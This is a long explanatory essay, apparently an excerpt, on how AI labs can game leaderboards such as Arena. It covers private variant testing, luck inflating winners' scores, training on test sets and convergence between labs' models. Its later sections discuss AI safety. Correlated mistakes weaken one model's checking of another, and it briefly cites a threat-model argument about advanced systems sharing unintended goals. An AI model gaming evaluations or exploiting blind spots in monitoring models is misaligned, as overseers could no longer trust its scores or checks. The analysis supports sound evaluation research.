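A new entry's score has a standard error of about 5 points. The model that led Arena in November 2026 had about 4,300 votes and a margin of error of 10 points, which is roughly two standard errors. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of ten identical entries would score 7.7 points too high on average. Neighbouring models in that week's top five were at most 7 points apart.

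In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the organisers. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the two margins of error overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. The margins were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two identical entries would differ by 12 points on average. But a lab exploits this noise when it picks the better of two scores. A lab that kept the 1069 and withdrew the 1052 would have gained places without improving anything.

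The argument over how much labs can gain this way is about two different quantities. Arena simulated 50 identical entries with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points, almost exactly what the formula gives for a standard error of 5. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a far larger gain, but they report its size inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

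Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains the discrepancy. Singh and colleagues drew their variants' scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, and the width determines the gain. For 20 variants to yield a gain of 50 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Random variation in the votes is smaller than that, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

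A lab's candidate models often differ in true score, since the lab usually ends up with several that are good at different things. If ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error of each measured score is 5, the variant with the highest measured score will be about 17 points above the average one. Nearly 14 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and the other 3 or so are luck.

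Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. Without the private test, Cohere could easily have released the less popular version.

Luck also can't easily explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. Choosing the luckiest of 27 identical models would add about 10 points to the score. By comparison, 39 points separated first place from 22nd in November 2026. Meta most likely made a version that Arena's voters actually preferred, then released a different one.

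The part of a score that is due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a score by 7.7 points and the next 27,000 don't, the combined score is less than one point too high. But labs advertise their rank on release day, as Meta did, before many votes have come in.

### What Arena changed

Arena's first defence was that it publishes a score only for the version a lab releases, so labs can't simply report their best result. Willison found this unconvincing, because a lab can look at all its scores and then release the version that did best.

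Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out its current rules.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives the results of private tests only to the lab, which may withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Labs may test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints" |
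| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Arena retires models for reasons such as age, price and availability, whatever their licence |
| Show models to visitors in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these, but it has made other changes that help. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive if the lab tested the model anonymously before release. This is stricter than its original plan, which would have applied only when a lab tested more than ten models in parallel. Since July 2025, Arena has also discarded many votes on the most frequently repeated requests, about 10% of all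 votes, which makes memorising them less useful. It also gives more weight to contests between models that visitors see less often, so that popular models don't dominate the calculation.

Today's rules would probably have prevented the Llama 4 episode. Arena lists only models available to the public. A lab that wants to show a model there shortly before release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Labs still have the same reason to test many variants and release the one voters like best.

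### A ranking that makes copies useless

Hays and colleagues studied a public form of the same tactic, in which a lab enters several copies of a model and keeps them all on the leaderboard. They call each copy a "lottery ticket" with its own chance of coming first. Adding a copy also changes the competition, because every other model is now compared with it, but they prove that this effect is small. A copy is therefore worth entering when the model has a reasonable chance of winning, but not when it is certain to win or lose.

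In simulations based on Arena's data, some models rose considerably after their lab added only one or a few copies. Entering similar models has some of the same effect. Six of the top ten entries on Arena in November 2026 were versions of Claude. These presumably differ more than copies do, but chance affects each one's score separately, so Anthropic is more likely to place high with six entries than with one.

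Under You-Rank-We-Rank, a proposed remedy, each lab ranks its own models before the votes are counted. If the votes put two of those models in the opposite order, both get the lower of the two scores.

Suppose a lab enters two copies of a model and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1500 and B scores 1490, the votes match the lab's ranking, and its best score is 1500. If A scores 1500 and B scores 1510 by luck, the votes don't match the ranking, so both copies get 1500. In both cases, the lab's best score is the same as if it had entered only copy A.

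The method also gives labs a reason to rank their models honestly. If a lab ranks a model whose true score is 1450 above one whose true score is 1500, it will usually lower the better model's leaderboard score to about 1450. An honest ranking makes the whole leaderboard more accurate because it adds information that the votes lack. In simulations, accuracy improved even when labs made mistakes about their own models.

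The protection isn't perfect, because copies still change the competition for other models and a lab might gain something from that. Hays and colleagues prove an upper limit on this gain that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes for each pair of models, so quadrupling the votes halves the limit.

A bigger problem is that their analysis assumes every entry is public. If a lab tests 27 variants in private and enters only one, as Meta did, it has nothing to rank, and the method can't correct for the selection. The method would work in that case only if Arena also published the private scores, as Singh and colleagues recommended.

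### When pleasing voters helps users

LMArena argues that private testing is useful because it "helps providers identify their best models". Labs have to choose among their candidates, and thousands of votes from real people are a better guide than the opinions of a few employees. A chat assistant that more people enjoy talking to is a better product in at least one important respect. By that reasoning, the 14 points of real preference in the earlier example benefit users, and only the 3 points of luck are misleading.

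How far this holds depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as the lab's customers. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, who like puzzles and trick questions. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited requests to 12,000 characters, so visitors couldn't ask a model to read a long contract.

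Voters can also be wrong about what serves them. El and Zou's experiments suggest that training a model on votes can make it both more persuasive and more likely to invent details.

The same tuning can therefore be an improvement for one customer and gaming for another. The defence is weakest for Llama 4, because people who downloaded Maverick didn't get the version that voters had preferred. If Meta had released the chat version and said what it was for, critics would have had much less to complain about.

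### Winning by luck on fixed tests

Luck affects scores on benchmarks with fixed questions as well as rankings based on votes. A benchmark samples a limited number of tasks, and a model may happen to be good at the ones chosen. The model in first place is more likely than most to have been lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Economists call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the item is worth.

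Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on 14 benchmark tests. One was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks. Their snapshot had 173 entries, and the two leaders were tied at 79.2%. They estimated the inflation in three steps:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on those tasks alone.
2. Compare the winner's score on the drawn tasks with the same model's score on all 500. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the difference.
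3. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a test with 500 tasks is less noisy than one with 268.

For SWE-bench Verified, the result was 0.9 percentage points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In the redrawn tests, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that 13 models belong in the top group and that the test can't reliably separate them.

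Across the 14 tests, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeded one point on seven tests, and on 12 tests more than one model belonged in the top group. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose a winner using half of each test's tasks and measured its performance on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

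Luck can inflate a leaderboard's top score even when nobody cheats. If a model tops one test and then disappoints on a new one, its developer may have trained it for the first test, or it may have been lucky. Adding tasks reduces the inflation from luck, but slowly, because it shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving it on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks in total.

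### Training on the test

A more direct way to cheat is to train the model on the test's questions. Many leaderboards combine several test sets into one ranking, so a developer may have to do this for more than one set. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many test sets a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

How much a developer gains by training on a test set depends on how the leaderboard combines scores. In a hypothetical leaderboard with ten test sets and about 100 models, one developer's model scores 60% on every set and beats half its rivals, while the leader scores 70% and beats 95% of them. If the developer trains its model on one set, the model's score on that set rises to 100%.

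If the leaderboard uses the average score, training on each of the ten sets adds 4 points to a model's average, so training on three is enough to overtake the leader. If it uses the mean win rate, the share of rivals a model beats on a typical set, training on each set adds only 5 points, so a developer whose model is 45 points behind has to train on nine of the ten.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. For each model on a leaderboard, they worked out the smallest number of sets needed to rig the ranking in its favor. On MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, the median was 16 subjects under the average score and 44.5 under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, it was 13 tasks under the average and 22 under the mean win rate. Ranking by the median score was slightly easier to rig than ranking by the average, at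 12 tasks.

These figures are based on the assumption that training on a test set moves a model to the top of the ranking on that set and leaves its other scores unchanged. They show how vulnerable a leaderboard is to cheating, not how often anyone cheats. A drawback of the mean win rate is that it ignores the size of each win, so a model that is far better than its rivals gets no more credit than one that is barely better.

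Outsiders can seldom tell whether a lab has trained on a test, because labs keep their training data secret. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The two organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI advertised its o3 model's results on the test in December 2024, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft call this a scandal. OpenAI had an opportunity that its rivals lacked, but that isn't evidence that it trained on the problems.

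Labs also get high scores without deception, by spending heavily on computing power. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 critical studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to do well on a single test, ARC-AGI. Spending that much on one result is strong evidence that a lab wants it.

### High scores and reliability

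A model can earn a high score fairly and still be less dependable than the score suggests. For example, a model that gets 97% of a test's questions right with one try at each may score lower if someone asks it every question five times and counts only the questions it gets right every time.

If the model always misses the same 3% of questions, its score stays at 97%. If it has an independent 3% chance of a mistake on every try, whatever the question, its score falls to 86%.

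Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. A model with an independent 3% chance of making a mistake at each step will complete twenty steps without error only 54% of the time. For someone who wants a model to process invoices unsupervised, this completion rate matters more than whether the model scored 96% or 98% on the first try.

Leaderboards that count one try per question give labs little credit for fixing rare mistakes. If that leads a lab to neglect reliability, competing for rank could make its models less safe, even without any copying. But a model's scores can't show whether a lab put rank ahead of reliability, or whether the model's mistakes would be dangerous. Singh and colleagues' study is similarly limited as evidence about safety, because it counted the variants that Meta tried out on voters but didn't examine what safety testing Meta did on them.

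## Whether labs' models are becoming alike

Meta did not copy other labs when it tuned Llama 4. If labs do copy one another, outsiders should be able to find signs of it by testing the models they release. Close scores show only that the models have converged in overall performance. Imitation should also make their strengths and weaknesses more alike.

Cosine similarity measures likeness in profile. It compares the proportions between a model's scores and ignores their size. For two models with scores *a* and *b* in two skills, it is

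$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2}}$$

Suppose model A scores 80 in maths and 60 in writing, and model B scores 40 and 30. B is half as good at both, but the proportions are the same, so the cosine is 1. Model C scores 60 in maths and 80 in writing, the reverse of A. The cosine of A and C is still 0.96, because each has plenty of both skills. Subtracting the average score of 70 first brings out the difference. A becomes +10 and −10, C becomes −10 and +10, and the cosine is −1. (Active Share, the nearest equivalent for funds, compares a portfolio with an index, while cosine similarity compares two labs directly.)

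### How labs could end up alike without copying

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen use this measure in a mathematical model of leaderboard competition. Each of *N* labs chooses how much to invest in several inputs, *x*. Its production function, which is its own way of turning investment into skill, then gives it a level θ in each skill. Lab *i* tries to maximise

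$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c\left(\sum_k x_{ik}\right)$$

Here σ is the lab's chance of winning a vote, which rises with its lead in a skill, *w* is the weight the leaderboard gives that skill, and *c* is the cost of the investment. The first part is the lab's average win rate against its rivals. A lab therefore benefits from any increase in its win rate, whereas labs in Hays and colleagues' model benefit only from coming first.

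If the labs have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they all invest identically and every cosine is 1. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no lab can do better by changing only its own plan. If the equilibrium is stable, slightly different production functions lead to slightly different profiles. The labs face the same costs and scoring, so the same plan is best for all of them, even though none copies a rival's methods.

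Comparative advantage can keep labs' models from becoming alike. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two labs compete in two equally weighted skills, which could be maths and writing. The first lab is four times as productive in maths as in writing, and the second is the reverse. Each unit of investment costs the equivalent of 5.6 percentage points of win rate. In equilibrium, each lab puts one unit into its strong skill and nothing into the other, so the cosine is 0. The first lab wins two-thirds of the maths contests and one-third of the writing contests, or half overall. Investing in writing as well would initially raise its overall win rate by only 2.8 points per unit, half the cost.

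However, the scoring can make labs' profiles alike even when their methods differ. In another example, one skill carries 65% of the weight. Suppose that skill is coding and the two inputs are expert-written examples and automated practice. The first lab learns coding mainly from automated practice and the second mainly from expert-written examples. In equilibrium, each lab spends its whole budget on the input that teaches it coding. Their methods have nothing in common, but the cosine similarity of their profiles is 0.99999.

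These results depend on scoring that rewards small improvements smoothly. If a small lead decides almost every contest, there may be no equilibrium. Two tied labs would each gain by investing a little more, and a lab far behind would gain by overtaking the leader.

### What labs' scores show

Raman and colleagues used Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared the ratings of each lab's highest-rated model in eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing, and subtracted each lab's overall strength and each category's average before calculating cosine similarities.

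The average cosine similarity between pairs of labs was −0.048. Randomly shuffling the scores among labs gave −0.051, which is practically the same. The paper concludes that there is little evidence of one profile common to all labs.

The average cosine is weak evidence for this, though, because subtracting each category's average removes whatever the labs have in common. Even if every lab drifted towards the same profile, the cosines between the remaining differences would still average slightly below zero. The differences would shrink, however, so their size is a better test. In Raman and colleagues' data, the differences grew at first and then shrank, so labs have recently become less specialised.

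Some differences between labs have lasted. Of 104 combinations of lab and category, 29 stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. For instance, Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category, and Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. Some labs also resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Google's and Meta's models are relatively good at creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's are relatively good at following instructions and handling long requests.

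Labs improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Across 106 changes of top model at 12 labs, for every additional 10 points by which a lab had trailed the best rival in a category, its new model improved by an additional 4.8 points in that category. Some of this could be a statistical illusion, since an unluckily low score makes a model look further behind and its successor look more improved. Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes in half to measure that effect and found that it would account for only about one point.

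A lab can trail in a subject because its own model is weak or because a rival's is unusually strong. In an analysis that separated the two, the lab's own weakness predicted improvement, but the rival's strength had no detectable effect. That counts somewhat against imitation, since a lab that chased its rivals' successes should improve most where those rivals excel. A lab can make its scores more even across subjects by improving its worst one, without looking at anyone else's model.

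The evidence that models are converging in level is much clearer. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. Several versions of the same model filling the top ranks can't explain all of this, because the number of labs with a model within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

Over the same period, customers spread out across labs. OpenRouter lets customers use many labs' models. Raman and colleagues measured the effective number of labs in its traffic, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four labs with 25% each count as 4, but one lab with 70% and three with 10% each count as 1.9. The effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

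Raman and colleagues find this encouraging because it may mean that customers are choosing among models with distinct strengths. But customers looking for the lowest price would also spread out if the models were interchangeable. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its customers are probably more willing than most to switch models. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that the data don't show that leaderboards caused any of these changes.

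Scores on fixed tests suggest that models differ in their relative strengths, but only slightly. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two tests was 0.73, and 0.68 when the tests covered different kinds of skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large factor behind models' scores, general capability, and a second that was only borderline significant. Models that score high on the second factor tend to be good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths.

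### Similar answers to open questions

Two models with the same scores could still write quite different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of the lists.

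Answers from different labs' models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Whether 0.71 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but two answers about iPhone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Half scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed 0.8 two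 to three times as often, so the shared topic explains only part of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models often compare time to a river. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% included a river. They object to describing the answers as two clusters, because the rest used dozens of other images and time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and rivers are a common choice. There is some evidence that people vary more, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

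### Shared mistakes

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models are alike than shared right answers. Two good students will agree on most of an exam because each question has one right answer, but a teacher who finds the same odd mistakes on both papers may suspect copying. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

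Shared wrong answers don't establish that the models influenced one another, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Variation in difficulty also makes unrelated models' results match more often. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Each scores 60% overall. If they had the same scores but every question were equally hard, both would be right or both wrong on 52% of the questions. Because the difficulty varies, this happens on 70%.

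In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This correction can also hide real similarity, because difficulty can only be estimated from which questions models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when other companies' models were included. On the Hugging Face data, models still clustered by origin after the correction, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity there is real, but they couldn't tell whether the same was true on HELM.

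A test's format can also mislead. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended on a single small model.

Comparing pairs of models from the same lab with pairs from different labs avoids part of the problem, because a hard question is hard for both kinds of pair. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models from nine companies the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better when the right choice was already known. The table gives the average correlation between models' errors.

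| Source | Task | Models from the same lab | Models from different labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | A mixture of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | A harder multiple-choice test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging answers | 0.40 (Google's Gemini only) | 0.42 (frontier models only) |

Models from one lab share training data, methods and staff, but their errors were hardly more alike than those of models from competing labs. So most of what causes shared errors is common to the whole industry or comes from the questions themselves. The questions can't fully explain the shared errors in the judging task, because the errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. The frontier models shared mistakes that the open-weight ones mostly didn't make. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* doesn't identify the cause.

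Results on other tasks vary widely. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though those people answered different questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models' errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59, with no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between the two best models tested, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12 over 62 tasks, so better models don't always make similar errors.

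Inferring shared mistakes from similar writing is also risky. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests with their mistakes on ten other tests. It scored shared mistakes from 0 (chance) to 1, with the estimate of chance accounting for how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs of models whose answers were most similar in meaning scored 0.141, almost the same as the 0.139 for the least similar pairs.

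Tieman and Markou did better with a measure based on file compression. Two texts that share patterns of wording can be compressed further together than separately. Shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs on this measure to 0.086 among the least similar. Even the least similar pairs were above chance, which suggests that tempting questions don't fully explain the shared mistakes.

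### Explanations other than herding

The table lists five possible causes of similarity among labs' models, including herding for reputation, and gives evidence that would point to each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shared methods and data | Models trained on the same text share mistakes, even if their makers had no contact |
| Staff moving between labs | A lab's next model resembles those of the lab it has just hired from |
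| Training on rivals' outputs | A newer model repeats an older one's peculiar phrases and errors, but not the reverse |
| The same customers | Models grow alike in the skills that customers pay for and stay different in others |
| Herding for reputation | A lab abandons a method that its own experiments favour because rivals use another |

Nearly every frontier lab trains the same basic type of neural network on much of the public internet, then turns it into a chat assistant. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues traced models' similarity to shared training text, training on other models' outputs, and similar methods for shaping behaviour after initial training. Jiang and colleagues also suspect shared data and machine-written text, but say the causes are unclear because labs are secretive about training.

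Some models are too similar for any of the looser explanations to account for. In Kim and colleagues' data, one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A common origin seems much more likely than two companies separately making the same choices.

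*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives the customer explanation some theoretical support. In it, competing platforms choose which model to offer to several types of user. A small advantage with the largest group can outweigh everything a platform could gain from the smaller ones. If a third model that is fairly good for everyone is added, both platforms can therefore choose it without either following the other, and the smaller groups end up worse off.

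The effect of staff moves is harder to judge. Researchers who change labs take what they know with them, but testing whether this makes models more alike would require matching dated hiring records with changes in the models' behaviour.

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and several labs soon released reasoning models of their own. This is weak evidence about their motives, because the method worked and was worth adopting regardless of rankings.

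Methods that turned out badly would be more informative. A lab that copies to learn should drop a borrowed method that does poorly in its own experiments, but a lab that copies for protection has a reason to keep using it, because investors may forgive a failure that its rivals share. Internal records of such decisions could distinguish these motives, especially if they showed what the lab believed before it learned of the rival's choice. Such records were not available for any of the studies above.

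Outsiders could also check the prediction from Zwiebel's model that the strongest and weakest labs imitate least. Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models had the most similar errors, which suggests the opposite for the strongest labs. But errors are only an indirect sign of method, and the strongest labs may simply have learned the same things.

### Whether likeness makes AI safer

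Shared mistakes matter most when people use one model to check another. Suppose a model writes a dangerous flaw into 1% of its programs, and a second model reviewing them misses 10% of flaws. If the two make unrelated mistakes, one program in 1,000 is released with a flaw. If the second model misses half of the flaws the first one makes, the figure is one in 200. Kim and colleagues found a real version of this problem when they used one model to grade others. It overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

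Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The six frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they were worth about 1.9. Mixing in open-weight models helps because their errors are less related to the frontier models'.

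Averages over pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 companies on competition maths problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. The correlations between pairs implied that the models would all fail on only about 2%. The 5.2% comes from 17 problems, though, and a few faulty answer keys could account for some of them.

The argument for similar models is that fewer different designs could go wrong. Suppose four labs each build a powerful system, and any given design has a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

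| | Four unrelated designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one system causes a disaster | 34% | 10% |
| Chance that all four do | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average number of disasters | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The shared design is much safer if a single disaster would be irreversible, but variety is safer if the world could recover from one and the three sound systems could help contain the fourth. For everyday harms such as bad medical advice, the average number matters most, and similarity between the models makes little difference to it.

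The 10% needn't stay the same, either. When all labs use one design, safety researchers have only one to study, and a fault found at one lab is a warning to the rest. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a related point about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They think discrimination might be easier to detect and correct if every employer used the same algorithm, and they find many objections to such uniformity weaker than critics suppose. They also argue that a shared algorithm needn't leave more people unemployed, since the number of jobs is fixed. That argument, one of their main ones, doesn't carry over to AI safety, because the number of accidents isn't fixed.

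A strong objection to uniformity among algorithms also applies to frontier AI models. A varied group of algorithms pools more information and explores more options. If every lab follows the same design, none of them may discover a safer one.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that if advanced systems are built alike, whether the first has the goals its makers intended will largely determine whether later ones do. In Choi and colleagues' model, a head start is more valuable when labs' systems carry similar risks, so labs might also release such systems sooner.

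Most of the measurements above cover exam questions and chat, and dangerous faults may not follow the same pattern. In Arena's safety test, the worst model complied with dangerous requests about twelve times as often as the best, so those labs' safeguards differed widely.

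## Who rewards a high rank

Labs that tune their models for Arena presumably expect something in return. Investors, journalists, customers and employees could all reward a high rank, and all of them talk about rankings. It is harder to establish whether a ranking changes how they spend their money and time.

### Investors

The Japanese bank MUFG follows AI leaderboards. Its short note *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) lists Arena's top five for each July since 2023. It also warns that the differences between first and tenth place are often statistically insignificant, which makes them a poor basis for investment decisions.

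Claims that rankings affect where money goes tend to come without data. Hays and colleagues write that investors, consumers and technology companies treat such rankings as economically relevant, but they cite one source for each group and measure nothing themselves. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, assumes in its note *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* that rankings affect budgets and headlines, but gives no figures.

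Share prices are better evidence, because they reflect what investors did. An event study compares a share's return around some event with the return it would normally have had. In the simplest version, the normal return depends only on the whole market's return:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R_{\text{share}} - (\alpha + \beta R_{\text{market}})$$

Researchers estimate α and β from earlier data. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, so that β is 1.2 and α is 0. If the market rises 1% on the day of a release and the share rises 3%, the abnormal return is 1.8%.

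*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the days around the releases, shares in the companies most exposed to AI did better than shares in the least exposed. Investors evidently treat a new frontier model as news, but the paper compares groups of companies, not labs. A model ranked third on the leaderboards could lift a chipmaker's shares as much as one ranked first.

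*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how yields on US government bonds, the returns investors get for holding them, changed around each of 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by over 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected general AI to arrive sooner.

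Andrews and Farboodi wanted to find out whether investors think AI could transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. People who are less sure of their future income save more, so rates should fall. In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as a disaster or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. They also list other explanations, including that good news about AI shifts wealth to people who save a lot.

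None of this concerns rewards for rank. A government bond pays the same whether Google or OpenAI is ahead, and Andrews and Farboodi used Arena only to choose which labs to include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) does not concern rewards for rank either. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones.

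A cleaner test would look at share prices on days when Arena changes its method. When Arena discarded many repeated requests in July 2025, any model that changed rank did so because of the new method, not because the model had changed. If its developer's share price moved too, the change in rank would be the likely cause. But Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect on their shares might be too small to detect. Anthropic's shares should be more informative, though they have traded only since November 2026.

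Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public that month, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its best model ranked fifth on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November, so investors didn't insist on first place there. They may still have cared about Arena's programming leaderboard, which an Anthropic model led by a wide margin.

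Before the sale, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argued that the company's lasting advantage was its programming tool, Claude Code, rather than its benchmark scores. Customers build the tool into their own systems, which makes it hard to replace. PitchBook gives a benchmark lead a half-life of six to 12 months. With a nine-month half-life, a 20-point lead would shrink to 10 points after nine months and 5 after 18. An investor who believes this should pay little for rank alone. There is no clear public evidence that a high rank raised the price of any lab's funding round.

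Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi can earn money directly from rank by betting on which company's model will top Arena on a given date. A contract that pays $1 if Google leads costs about 70 cents when traders think the chance is 70%. The money passes between traders, and none of it goes to the labs. The markets' main effect on the leaderboard may be to give outsiders a reason to manipulate the votes.

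Prediction markets on a lab's value are more relevant. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter article about the document Anthropic filed before selling shares, reports that the company's value on these markets fell by about 4% in response to disappointing revenue figures. Nobody seems to have checked whether such prices also respond to changes in rank.

### Arena's own business

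Investors have also put money into Arena. The table combines figures from LMArena (2026), The Next Web (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | none |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
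| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

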